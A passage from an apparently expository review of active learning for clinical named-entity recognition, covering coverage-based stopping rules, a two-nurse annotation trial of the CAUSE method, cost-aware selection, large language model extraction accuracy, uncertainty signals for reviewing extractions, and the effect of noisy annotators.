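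Their method ranks sentences by the expected number of entities. Every entity has exactly one B tag, so this number is the sum of the B-tag probabilities over the words of the sentence. In the earlier example, "Given aspirin heparin", the model might give a probability of 0.50 to two drugs, 0.45 to one drug that starts at "aspirin", and 0.05 to no drug. "Aspirin" then has a 0.95 chance of beginning an entity and "heparin" has a 0.50 chance, for a total of 1.45 expected entities.

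The same sums provide a stopping rule:

Estimated coverage = entities marked so far / (entities marked so far + expected entities in the unread sentences)

If the annotator has marked 950 entities and the expected number in the unread sentences is 50, the estimated coverage is 95%.

Tsuruoka and colleagues simulated this on newswire and on biomedical abstracts, taking one entity type at a time and adding 100 sentences per round. When they stopped at an estimated coverage of 99%, the annotator would have read 52.4% of the sentences on average and found 99.0% of the entities.

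| Entity type | Sentences that contain it | Sentences read | Entities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA names | 4.4% | 13.5% | 99.2% |
| Cell lines | 15.5% | 50.7% | 99.6% |
| Miscellaneous names (news) | 19.2% | 38.5% | 96.9% |
| DNA names | 28.3% | 64.2% | 99.8% |

They left out proteins, which occur in 70% of the sentences, because an annotator could skip so little.

In the RNA run, the coverage estimate started at 17.4%, when true coverage was 0.4%, but from the sixth round it was usually within one or two percentage points of the true figure. Near the end the estimate was too low, so the annotator spent the last six rounds reading 600 sentences that contained no RNA names. True coverage was more than a percentage point below the 99% estimate for only one of the eight entity types, miscellaneous names.

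Ranking by expected entities is close to relevance sampling, which did badly when Lewis and Gale used it to train a classifier. The ranking works here because the aim is to find entities, and obvious ones count as much as difficult ones.

The main risk is that the estimate relies on the model's own probabilities. A model that labels every "MS" as morphine would rank "MS stable" at the bottom of a search for problems, and the sentence would add almost nothing to the expected number of unread problems. The estimate could then reach 99% even if the annotator had missed every multiple sclerosis patient on a ward. Tsuruoka and colleagues ran each test within a single kind of text, where this is less likely.

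### The trial with two nurses

*An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* is one of the few studies that tested a strategy both in a simulation and with clinicians. The researchers developed CAUSE, which picks the most uncertain sentence from each of the most uncertain clusters. They used 20,423 sentences from the i2b2 notes and kept a fifth for testing. In the simulation they compared CAUSE with plain least confidence and random selection, stopping each run at about 7,200 words to match two hours of work at one word per second.

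| | Area score | Final F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| CAUSE | 0.839 | 0.713 |
| Random selection | 0.812 | 0.696 |
| Least confidence | 0.782 | 0.697 |

The area score is the area under the learning curve divided by the largest area the developers thought possible, which assumes an F-measure of 0.75 from the first minute to the last. Multiplying the score by 0.75 gives the average F-measure over the run, which is about 0.63 for CAUSE, 0.61 for random selection and 0.59 for least confidence.

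Least confidence matched random selection at the end of the run but had a lower average, so it must have been behind for much of the run. Clancy and colleagues had also seen no early benefit from it. A model trained on a handful of sentences estimates its own uncertainty poorly, and two hours of labelling may be too little to improve those estimates. CAUSE's advantage in simulation probably comes as much from its clusters as from its uncertainty scores.

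The developers then recruited two nurses with some experience of reviewing charts. The nurses studied the i2b2 guidelines, compared their labels with the reference labels one sentence at a time, and practised for several sessions. The following week, each nurse labelled randomly chosen sentences in four half-hour sessions, with breaks between them. A week later, each did the same with sentences that CAUSE selected.

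| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, CAUSE | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, CAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words in those sentences | 8,023 | 6,333 | 7,325 | 6,455 |
| Words per minute | 68 | 53 | 62 | 54 |
| Entities marked | 945 | 926 | 882 | 948 |
| Entities marked per minute | 7.88 | 7.72 | 7.35 | 7.90 |
| Area score | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| F-measure after 120 minutes | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

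Random selection worked better for the first nurse, and CAUSE worked better for the second. CAUSE chose much longer sentences, and the nurses also read them more slowly. The simulation had allowed every method the same 7,200 words, but the nurses got through 10% to 12% fewer with CAUSE and 2% to 11% more with random selection.

Each nurse marked between seven and eight entities a minute, whether the sentences were long or short. A CAUSE sentence contained almost three times as many entities as a randomly chosen one and took almost three times as long to label. Two hours of work therefore produced roughly the same number of labelled entities under either method, so CAUSE could train a better model only if the entities in its sentences were more informative.

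For both nurses, the better model also came from the week with more marked entities. The first nurse marked 19 more in the random week, and the second marked 66 more in the CAUSE week. The final F-measures differed by only 0.014 and 0.009, so a nurse working slightly faster or slower in one week could explain the results just as well as the choice of sentences.

The order in which the nurses used the two methods adds to the doubt. Both started with random selection, so they had more practice with the task and the software by the time they used CAUSE. But their longest practice sessions had also used random sentences, which may have prepared them better for short sentences than for long ones. The MITRE team, which was comparing two ways of presenting text, had half of its eight annotators start with each. One of the two nurses could likewise have started with CAUSE, though the sample would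 still have been only two people.

The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a true saving of 10% or 20%, so it isn't evidence that CAUSE doesn't work. It does show that the simulation couldn't predict the result, because the developers had assumed that all words take the same time to annotate, while CAUSE was picking sentences full of entities, which take longer.

### Other projects with real annotators

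Kholghi, Sitbon and colleagues (2017) came to a more favourable conclusion in *Active learning reduces annotation time for clinical concept extraction*. They report that active learning significantly reduced the time needed to label clinical concepts by hand, and that pre-annotation by the actively trained model reduced it further. They also found that the number of concepts in a text predicts labelling time well, which agrees with the nurses' steady pace. If labelling time depends mainly on the number of concepts, a strategy saves time by getting a good model from fewer of them, and gains little by choosing sentences that contain more.

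Pre-annotation gave better suggestions when the seed set was carefully chosen than when it was random. Any time saved by pre-annotation is separate from time saved by selection, since a team can also pre-annotate randomly chosen sentences. Clancy and colleagues suspected that pre-annotation accounted for much of the benefit that others had credited to active learning.

*Leveraging deep active learning to identify low-resource mobility functioning information* (Le, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer project, which built a dataset on how well patients can move about. Hospital notes mention this only occasionally. Two medical students corrected a model's tags on 125 sentences a week, and each weekend the team retrained the models and reranked the remaining sentences. At that pace, the final dataset of 4,265 sentences and 11,784 entities would take about 34 weeks.

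The team used a committee of two models. In earlier work, one had found most of the mobility entities but marked too many, while the other had been precise but missed more. The team averaged the models' vote entropy, a measure of their disagreement, over the words in each sentence and multiplied this average by how typical the sentence was. Without the weighting for typicality, this average had done worse than random selection in Settles and Craven's tests.

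Le and colleagues labelled the top of the ranking every week. This procedure produced no random sample of the same size for comparison, so it can't show how much time the committee saved.

A simpler step probably saved more time. Before any active learning, the team searched the notes for about 200 words related to movement, such as "gait", and kept only the sentences that contained at least one. This cut the pool from 271,827 sentences to 22,894, but it also meant that the students never saw sentences that described a patient's mobility without using any of these words.

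The committee also helped little with the rarest entities. The 20 starting sentences contained only 27 mentions of assistance, such as a walking frame or a helper, and 33 of measured quantities. The first models scored zero on both, so the team selected sentences only by disagreement about actions, such as walking. The final dataset contains 5,511 actions but only 306 mentions of assistance, and the best F-measures were 0.84 for actions and 0.62 for assistance.

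### Dividing by the predicted time

If long sentences cost more, a strategy can take that into account. The usual approach is to predict how long each sentence will take and divide the sentence's score by it:

Score = informativeness / predicted annotation time

When a model is 98% confident about every word, least confidence scores a 12-word sentence at 0.22 and a 27-word one at 0.42, so it ranks the longer sentence first. In the trial with two nurses, sentences of about these lengths took 11 and 31 seconds to label on average. Dividing each score by its labeling time gives 0.020 per second for the short sentence and 0.014 for the long one, which puts the short sentence first.

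The difficulty is predicting how long each sample will take to label. *Clinical text annotation* timed nine people as they labelled samples of clinical text. A linear model with eight factors explained 61% of the variation in time. The factors included who the annotator was and how far they were through the task, as well as features of the sentence. A prediction that ignores the annotator will therefore be less accurate, but a new annotator has no past timings to learn from.

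The number of entities would probably help most, but nobody knows it before labelling. So the strategy has to rely on the current model's estimate, which is least reliable at the beginning.

Clancy and colleagues had similar trouble with their eight annotators. Passages that took one person a long time were often quick for another. Their best model's predictions correlated at 0.75 with the true times, even though its inputs included information available only after annotation, such as the number of corrections the annotator made.

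They also point to an experiment by Settles, Craven and Friedland (2008), *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs*, in which predicted labelling times had a correlation of 0.85 with the true times. The predictions therefore explained about 72% of the variation, a better fit than in the nine-person study, though on different text. Even so, choosing sentences by informativeness per predicted second did worse than random selection on a similar labelling task. It did better than random only when the researchers used the true times, which no real project has in advance.

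Measuring annotation time can reverse other results too. Active learning usually shows the annotator single sentences from many documents. In a study by Clancy and colleagues, labelling scattered passages seemed to produce better models than labelling whole documents for the same number of words, but whole documents did slightly better for the same annotation time. That last difference was statistically significant, but the team warned that the measurements weren't independent of each other, so the test may have overstated its significance. All eight annotators preferred the scattered passages, and many found them more interesting.

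In the end MITRE left active learning out of its software. Clancy and colleagues wrote that no published work suggested it saved annotation time on this type of task. That was too strong even then, since cost-sensitive selection had saved time in simulations that used recorded annotation times. But they were right that few people had tested this with annotators at work.

A later method from the CAUSE team had more success. *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text* (Chen, 2015), a dissertation, added predicted annotation time to uncertainty and clustering. In simulation, the method reached an F-measure of 0.70 with about 33.3% less estimated time than random selection. With real annotators it also did better than random selection, and it saved one annotator up to 26.5% of the time.

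Wei and colleagues (2019) developed the idea further in *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text*. Their method, Cost-CAUSE, uses a sentence's words and grammar to predict how long it will take to annotate, then divides its informativeness by that time. In a study with annotators they had trained for the task, the method reduced annotation time by 20.5% to 30.2% compared with random selection.

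This is the best evidence that active learning can save clinical annotators' time, because it measures time directly and the saving is large enough to matter. But the annotators compared Cost-CAUSE only with random selection, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from dividing by time and how much from the clusters or the uncertainty scores. The method, the annotation software and both sets of user studies also come from the same line of work, and a team that develops a method will probably run it better than a hospital that installs it.

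It isn't clear why Cost-CAUSE succeeded where the 2008 attempt failed. The clusters may have kept the selection varied even when the predicted times were wrong. Annotation times may also be easier to predict for clinical sentences, many of which are short, formulaic lines such as prescriptions. The nurses' pace suggests that the number of entities in a sentence largely predicts how long it takes to annotate.

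### What practitioners report

Few teams time their annotators, so the other evidence is what teams report afterwards. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, in medicine and elsewhere. Of these, 63 had used active learning, and 33 described a project since 2020 in which people did the labelling.

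The 33 respondents called 91% of the projects successful and said active learning had been effective in 67%. When asked, 28 said they would use it again and two said they wouldn't. Uncertainty sampling was the most common strategy, usually with small language models.

These answers don't measure savings, because a team that labels its data once, with active learning, doesn't find out how long random selection would have taken. The gap between 91% and 67% also suggests that some projects succeeded without much help from active learning. The sample leans towards enthusiasts, since Romberg and colleagues emailed 601 people who had co-authored papers on the subject.

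The complaints may be more informative, because these respondents had reasons to be positive. They cited unsuitable annotation tools (24%), the work of setting up the system (21%) and the model's poor overall performance (21%). Only 9% said active learning had failed to reduce their effort. Among people who had never used it, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 37% expected it to be too much work to implement. Romberg and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are the same as in a 2009 survey: complicated setup, savings that nobody can estimate in advance, and inadequate tools.

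Waiting for the model to retrain is less of a concern than it was in 2009. More than half of the respondents would accept a day's wait between rounds. That would suit a clinician who labels for an hour each evening, since the model could retrain overnight.

The survey also covered how projects decide when to stop. Teams stopped when the budget ran out in 39% of projects, and when the model did well enough on a separate labelled test set in 30%. In 12% they stopped after a fixed number of rounds or items, and in 12% they used a stopping algorithm, of which Tsuruoka and colleagues' coverage rule is an example.

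Projects have some reason to stop when the money runs out, because a test set also takes expert time. The nurses' models were tested on 4,085 sentences that already had labels from the i2b2 competition. At the nurses' speed on random sentences, labelling them would have taken one person about 12 hours, compared with two hours for each trial. Most projects could manage with a much smaller test set, but active learning can't reduce the time needed to label it, because test items have to be chosen at random. If a project spends eight hours on training labels and two on test labels, a 25% saving in training time is a 20% saving overall.

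For clinical entity recognition, there is good evidence that uncertainty sampling reduces the number of sentences to label, but much weaker evidence that it reduces annotation time. Methods that also account for annotation time have saved roughly a fifth to a third of it in small studies by their own developers. Most of these experiments started with almost no labels and a simple tagging model, so a team whose model already recognises most drugs and diseases may gain less.

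Even a 25% saving in labelling time is worthwhile only if it covers the cost of setup. Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to connect the model, the ranking and the annotation tool, and a clinician's hour costs twice as much as the engineer's. The project then has to save 20 clinician hours to break even, so it must need at least 80 hours of labelling without active learning. Each nurse in the CAUSE trial labelled for four hours in the main sessions. Active learning could well be worth the setup for a project as large as the two medical students', which involved months of weekly batches. Random selection with pre-tagged text is probably the better choice for an afternoon's labelling.

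## What should clinicians label now that language models can extract the entities?

The nurses in the CAUSE trial were training a model that started with almost no labels. A hospital can now give a large language model a note and a written instruction and get a list of problems, treatments and tests before clinicians have labelled anything. Whether the hospital still needs labels, and which ones, depends on what it wants to extract.

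### How well language models extract clinical information

Language models do best on yes/no questions. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on ten such questions about 100 notes from a lung clinic at Stanford. The best model was right 97.5% of the time. Three lung physicians averaged 96.2%, even though the reference answers were their own consensus, which should have favoured them. Nearly every model could tell whether a patient had sarcoidosis, but most were between 80% and 90% accurate on whether breathing symptoms had got worse. The notes were often contradictory on that point, with "increased cough" in the history and "clinically stable" in the assessment.

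The same model can do much worse on another task. Three studies used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that hospitals can download and run on their own machines. Chen tested it on the lung notes. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (Yu, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used it to extract 52 values, such as heart volumes, from heart MRI reports. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) used it to fill in a 185-field form from ultrasound reports on endometriosis.

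| Task | Accuracy of gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about lung notes | 97.0% |
| Values from heart MRI reports | 96.1% |
| Choosing among seven types of lung disease | 88.0% |
| Ultrasound form, mostly multiple-choice fields | 86.0% |

A research assistant scored 98.4% on the ultrasound form. The model got 97% of dates and 93% of numbers right, but only 77% of multiple-choice fields, where it had trouble with negation and with matching synonyms to the form's vocabulary. These figures don't average to 86%, so Li and colleagues probably calculated them differently. The assistant's mistakes were mostly clerical, such as entering a three-dimensional measurement in one field instead of three. A prompt that stressed the seven most critical fields raised the model's accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%.

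Accuracy per field can also be high even when many documents contain an error. gpt-oss-20b got all 52 values right in only 49% of the heart MRI reports.

Named-entity recognition is harder still for a model that works from a prompt, because it has to find every entity and reproduce its exact wording. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, using case reports with 113 types of entity. They compared large language models with BERT, an older and much smaller model that tags words instead of writing an answer. Some of the models had only a prompt, while others were fine-tuned, or trained further, on 1,672 labelled sentences.

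| Model | F-measure, partial matches allowed | F-measure, exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model, prompt only | 0.337 | 0.218 |
| BERT models, fine-tuned | 0.836–0.841 | 0.764–0.803 |
| Language models with at least 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.882–0.914 | 0.840–0.880 |

The prompt named the entity types but gave no worked examples, so the models could not learn the annotation scheme's conventions. Even people who know a scheme disagree about how to apply it. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* describes a German study in which annotators agreed with each other at an F-measure of 0.87 on pathology reports and 0.72 on radiology reports. Small prompted models scored between 0.18 and 0.23, mainly because they missed most entities.

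Much of the difficulty is deciding where an entity begins and ends. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, a fine-tuned BERT-type model scored 0.73 on drug names under strict scoring and 0.89 when partial matches counted. For symptoms, which people describe in looser phrases, the scores were 0.38 and 0.67. A hospital that only needs to know which patients had a symptom can ignore most of the gap between the strict and partial scores.

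By contrast, Baroian (2025), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*, found that GPT-4o outperformed fine-tuned BERT-type models on patients' forum posts about drugs. GPT-4o reached an F-measure of 0.83 with a few examples in the prompt and 0.87 after fine-tuning on 100 examples, while the BERT-type models reached 0.60 to 0.64. The study was small and didn't tune the BERT-type models' settings, so it probably understates their performance.

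None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so a hospital could probably get better results from a prompt today. But labelled training text still seems worthwhile for a project that needs exact spans of many types, even though it takes a long time to produce. The Japanese test sentences contain about 35 marked entities each, so the training set probably contains nearly 60,000. At the two nurses' pace of seven to eight entities a minute, marking them would take more than 120 hours.

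### Writing rules, checking answers and building test sets

For simpler fields, clinicians can put their knowledge into the prompt. In Chen's study, the original prompt was only a question about whether the note documented that the patient had interstitial lung disease. A lung physician tried it on ten notes, looked at the mistakes and added rules. The final version lists the diagnoses, scan findings and drugs that count as a yes, and includes an instruction to trust the assessment when parts of the note conflict. Each prompt needed about three to five rounds of revision before the model got all ten notes right.

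The ten notes were a random sample, and Chen acknowledges that they missed unusual cases that another rule could easily have covered. Diversity sampling might help, since a physician who reads only ten notes learns little if they are all similar.

The test set took far more labelling than the prompts did. Three physicians each answered ten questions about each of 100 notes, for a total of 3,000 answers, and then met to settle their disagreements. Using a language model doesn't remove this work, because a hospital can't know that a prompt is 97% accurate without reliable answers to check the model's output against.

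Clinicians can also check the model's answers and use the corrected ones to train a smaller model. Yu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b extract the heart MRI values one at a time, and people reviewed only those with low confidence scores, fewer than 1% of the total. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data got 99.65% of the test values right and 90% of the reports completely right. Yu and colleagues describe no other manual annotation. If the test answers came from the same process, the 99.65% partly measures agreement with gpt-oss-20b, including on any mistakes that reviewers didn't check.

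Li and colleagues suggest using software to catch badly formatted dates and incomplete measurements, and having people check the multiple-choice and free-text fields. Some reports still need a full reading. The model's accuracy fell below 65% on a few that had unusual layouts or many negated findings, and a reviewer who expects only occasional errors might accept too many of its answers on these reports.

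### Choosing examples for the prompt

A prompt can also include worked examples, which an expert has to label. Examples usually help more when they resemble the text in question, so one common design keeps a store of labelled texts and adds the few most similar ones to each prompt. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ALLabel*, use active learning to decide which texts an expert should label for the store. With a budget of 50 labels and three examples per prompt, their method works like this:

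1. **Diversity** picks 10 texts. The method starts with the text least similar to the rest of the pool, then keeps adding the one farthest from everything already chosen, as in the core-set approach.
2. **Similarity** picks 30. A text earns one point for every other text that has it among its three closest matches, half a point for being a fourth-closest match, a third of a point for a fifth, and so on down to 30th place. The highest scorers go into the store.
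3. **Uncertainty** picks the last 10. The method finds the 10 texts with the worst matches in the store so far, then repeats the scoring to find examples that would serve those texts best.

The third stage assumes that the model will be unsure about a text when the store contains nothing like it. Despite its name, the stage never uses the model's confidence, so every choice depends only on how similar the texts are. The expert can therefore receive all 50 at once, without waiting for a model to retrain.

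Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on three sets of 498 to 696 passages about chemistry and materials.

| Dataset | 50 random labels | 50 labels chosen by ALLabel | All passages labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis of porous materials | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| General materials | 0.798 | 0.846 | 0.858 |
| Chemical reactions | 0.848 | 0.892 | 0.908 |

ALLabel scored within two percentage points of the full store with 5% to 9% of the passages labelled, while random selection needed 25% to 31%. Choosing the passages on which GPT-4o was least confident gave scores of 0.889, 0.807 and 0.856 with 50 labels, closer to random selection than to ALLabel.

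The similarity stage contributed most. Removing it reduced the score on the first dataset from 0.919 to 0.900, while removing either of the other stages lowered it by less than 0.01. This makes sense because an example in a prompt helps only with texts that resemble it, so typical texts are the most useful. The third stage can also select rarer texts, such as a few neurology notes in a mostly surgical pool, because it looks for texts on which the stored examples work poorly.

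ALLabel has not yet been shown to work on clinical notes. The experiments also drew examples and test passages from the same pool, so they are stronger evidence of savings in labelling a fixed collection than of savings on the notes a hospital will receive next month. They measured those savings in passages rather than in the expert's time.

### Finding the doubtful extractions

Reviewers who check only a model's doubtful answers need a signal that ranks answers by how doubtful they are. One source of such signals is the probability that a language model computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), but some hosted models don't provide these probabilities.

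| Signal | How it works | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | Gap between the two most likely tokens at the least certain point of the answer | Token probabilities |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found the tokens of its answer, on average | Token probabilities |
| Agreement between samples | Run the model several times with some randomness and compare the answers | Any model, at several times the cost |
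| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | Any model |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity | Downloadable model and expert-labelled errors |

A model can rank its errors below its correct answers even if it is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match its actual accuracy. For example, a model that gives 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.97 for every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. Uncertainty sampling requires only a good ranking, while a rule such as "check everything below 0.9" also requires calibrated confidence scores.

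*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026) compared several signals on reports of coronary CT scans. Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model, used the reports to assign each heart artery's narrowing to one of six bands, from 0% to 100%. Radiologists did the same for 1,077 arteries in 253 patients. The model disagreed with them on 110 arteries (10.2%), almost always by one band.

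The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column combines each signal with the artery's extracted narrowing, which artery it is and the patient's calcium score.

| Signal | AUC alone | AUC with the three facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.805 |
| Token margin | 0.580 | 0.862 |
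| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| Stated confidence | 0.727 | 0.825 |
| Stated ambiguity of the report | 0.729 | 0.825 |

The margin was the worst of these signals when used alone but the best in combination. Among arteries with the same three facts, each one-standard-deviation increase in margin-based uncertainty multiplied the odds of an error by about four. Without adjusting for those facts, the margin had no clear relationship with errors. Some arteries may have had small margins for reasons that seldom led to errors, which would make the margin informative only in comparisons between similar arteries.

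Ranked by margin alone, the less certain half of the arteries contained 69 of the 110 errors, while a random half would contain about 55, a small gain for reading 500 or so extractions. The three facts together ranked errors better than any single signal did, because some bands of narrowing are harder. The model matched the radiologists on 97% of healthy arteries but on only 70% of those narrowed by 25% to 49%. However, experts had to find the errors before the combined ranking could be fitted. Only one radiologist read each report, so some of those errors may be differences of opinion.

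Agreement between samples depends on how random the sampling is. Chen ran each lung question ten times. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with its randomness set to the minimum, gave nearly the same answers every time and was right only 70% of the time.

Yu and colleagues ran the model three times with a little randomness and averaged three scores, one for agreement among the runs and two from other checks. The first check tests whether a value is plausible for a human heart. The second tests the arithmetic. The ejection fraction must equal the stroke volume divided by the volume of the full ventricle, so values of 70 ml, 140 ml and 30% can't all be right. The arithmetic check works with any model and can also expose a mistake in the report itself.

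In a sample of 100 values with combined scores below 0.7, 42 were wrong, compared with one in a sample of 100 above 0.7. Reviewing only the values below this threshold catches many errors but may still miss most of them. If 100 of 10,000 values fall below it, reviewers will catch about 42 errors. A 1% error rate among the other 9,900 would leave 99 errors unreviewed. That rate comes from a single error in 100 values, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

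Probes rank errors best, at least in clinical summaries. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) ran discharge summaries through a model twice, once with the hospital record and once without. If the record mentions metoprolol, including the record should make the word much more probable. If the summary's author made the drug up, the record should make little difference. A classifier trained on these changes and other internal measurements learned which words lacked support.

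In the main comparison, the best probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94, while the spread of token probabilities scored 0.43 to 0.54, no better than guessing. A version of the agreement method scored 0.54 to 0.64. The probe doesn't need to run on the model that wrote the text, so a hospital could use a downloadable model to check summaries from a hosted one.

But the training data came from two medical experts who marked the unsupported passages in 200 summaries. Unsupported words are also rare, at about 2% of the text in the summaries a language model wrote. The best probe's average precision on those summaries was only 0.29, so reviewers would see many false alarms.

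### When the report is wrong or incomplete

An extraction can match the report exactly and still be wrong about the patient. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues also compared the model's extractions with later angiograms, a more reliable test in which doctors pass a catheter into the heart's arteries. The two differed on whether an artery was seriously blocked in 476 of 1,641 cases, or 29%.

The token margin barely helped predict these disagreements. Adding it to the three facts raised the AUC from 0.618 to 0.625, a difference that chance could explain. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.43. The interval excludes 1, yet the abstract gives a P value of 0.118 because that value is corrected for testing several signals at once. The uncorrected value is 0.017. Two signals based on the model's rating of the report's ambiguity passed the corrected test, but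 they raised the AUC by less than 0.02.

This is to be expected, because the model had usually extracted the report's findings correctly. For 138 arteries, the study had both a radiologist's reading of the report and an angiogram. The scan and angiogram results differed for 42 of them, and for 38 of those the model had extracted the report's finding exactly. The error or uncertainty was in the scan or its interpretation, so a clinician who checked the extraction against the report would have approved it.

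Missing information causes a related problem. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the unaltered questions, with 83% accuracy and an average stated confidence of 0.81. The researchers then replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

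| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.86 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 0.69 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 0.97 | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 1.00 | 76% |

GPT-5's confidence fell, but by far less than its accuracy. Token probabilities helped with only some models. Llama gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.28, close to an even split among four options, while stating a confidence of 0.97. GPT-4o's token probabilities averaged 0.88, so they didn't reveal the problem either. GPT-5's interface didn't provide token probabilities.

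The test only partly imitates an incomplete note, because the questions still contained all their clinical details. "None of the above" would therefore have been a more accurate option than "insufficient information". Tahermazandarani and colleagues also found that warning the models about possibly incomplete details barely changed their confidence, but this may have been reasonable, since no details were missing. The experiment does show that a model can stay confident when every substantive answer offered is wrong, which could easily happen with a form that has no box for the patient's actual condition.

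When a hospital uses uncertainty sampling on extractions, its choice of signal depends mainly on its access to the model. If the model is hosted and doesn't return probabilities, its stated confidence is a reasonable start, together with arithmetic checks where the fields allow them. If the model can be downloaded, perplexity looks like a better first ranking than the margin. Once experts have found a hundred or so errors, the hospital can combine the margin with the field type and the extracted value. A probe makes sense mainly for long summaries, if someone can pay for the expert labels.

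None of these rankings will reliably find a confident misreading or a fact that the note leaves out. An "MS" that the model confidently misreads as morphine will still be near the bottom of the list. Checking a random sample of confident answers would catch some of these misreadings. Finding errors or omissions in the note itself requires another source, such as a later test or the patient.

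## What happens when the expert is tired, biased or wrong?

Active learning normally treats the expert's label as the truth, which it is in most simulations. Real annotators make mistakes, and they tend to make more on the items a query strategy selects. Sentences that are hard for a model are often ambiguous, badly worded or full of rare terms, which makes them hard for people too.

### Errors on hard items

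Suppose a nurse mislabels 5% of easy sentences and 25% of hard ones, and one sentence in five is hard. In a random batch of 100, the nurse makes about nine errors, four on the 80 easy sentences and five on the 20 hard ones. In a batch of 100 hard sentences, the nurse makes about 25.

The hard batch may still be better for training, because it contains 75 correct labels on hard sentences and the random batch has only 15. As a crude measure, let a correct label be worth 1 on a hard sentence and v on an easy one, and let any wrong label cost 1:

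Hard batch = 75 − 25 = 50

Random batch = 15 + 76v − 9 = 6 + 76v

The hard batch is better when v is below about 0.58. A model that already tags easy sentences well learns little from another one, so v is close to zero. At the start of a project, the model may learn almost as much from an easy sentence as from a hard one, and then the random batch is better.

This averaging doesn't help when labels are used to catch harmful outputs. If a reviewer misjudges a quarter of the hard transcripts, a quarter of those decisions are wrong.

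The usual remedy is to have several people label each item and take the majority. With three independent annotators, two possible labels and an error rate of e for each person, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

Error of the majority = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three people label items with two possible answers, and each independently gets 25 in 100 wrong, their majority vote gets about 16 in 100 wrong but takes three times as many labels as using one person. Asking the third person only when the first two disagree gives the same answers with about 2.4 labels per item.

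But a team with a fixed budget can label fewer items if it labels each one several times. With 100 labels, it can label 100 hard sentences once, with 25 errors, or 33 of them three times each, with five errors. By the measure above, the smaller set is better only if a wrong label does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

Voting doesn't help when the annotators make the same mistake. If all three nurses have worked only on surgical wards, they may all misread the "MS" in "MS stable" as morphine and vote unanimously for the wrong label.

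### Eight strategies with real annotators

Studies of noisy labels usually simulate the annotators with weak classifiers. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired people instead for *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*. Freelancers earned 4 cents for each text they classified, with 3,000 texts drawn from each of three collections: news articles, complaints about financial products, and film plots. Nine or ten people labelled each text, and they could decline if unsure.

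The researchers then replayed these labels to a BERT model that started with 500 correctly labelled texts, and compared eight strategies over ten rounds. Entropy sampling and random selection both got each label from a randomly chosen worker, so any difference in label quality between the two comes from the texts they picked.

| Collection | Average worker's accuracy | Random picks labelled correctly | Entropy picks labelled correctly |
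|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 74% | 71% | 66% |
| Complaints | 79% | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 57% | 50% |

Workers labelled the texts selected by entropy correctly less often in all three collections. The gaps are only five to seven percentage points, and each average covers three runs, but this is direct evidence that texts with uncertain model predictions are also harder for people to label. BADGE combines uncertainty with diversity, and workers labelled its selections correctly about as often as random ones.

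Entropy sampling also trained the model poorly on news articles, where its results differed significantly from random selection's at every budget tested. Totakura and colleagues write that every strategy beat random selection on the complaints, but their own test found no detectable difference between entropy sampling and random selection (p = 0.47).

The news results have another explanation besides hard texts. The model was already about 89% accurate on news, compared with 74% for the average worker, and further labels hardly changed its accuracy. Further labels did improve it when the team started it with only 50 or 100 labelled texts. A project should therefore check that its annotators are more accurate than its model before it pays them to correct it.

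### More annotators or better ones?

Four of the eight strategies account for unreliable workers. ActiveLab and Incremental collect labels for the same text from several people, while CEAL and ImpOr try to find the one best person for each text. Each label cost between 1 and 10 units, depending on the worker's accuracy, and each strategy had a budget of 100 units a round.

Relabelling tended to do better. ActiveLab and Incremental were among the best on news, although ImpOr matched the relabelling strategies there. ActiveLab beat ImpOr on complaints, but its lead over CEAL wasn't statistically significant. Incremental came first on film plots.

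Totakura and colleagues explain the film results by label quality. Incremental requested labels for only four plots a round, and three were correct, while ImpOr requested 27, and 13 were correct. Label quality can't be the whole explanation, because CEAL's film labels were correct 82% of the time, more often than Incremental's, and its model still did worse. ImpOr also did well on news with only 28% of its labels correct, probably because the news model barely needed them.

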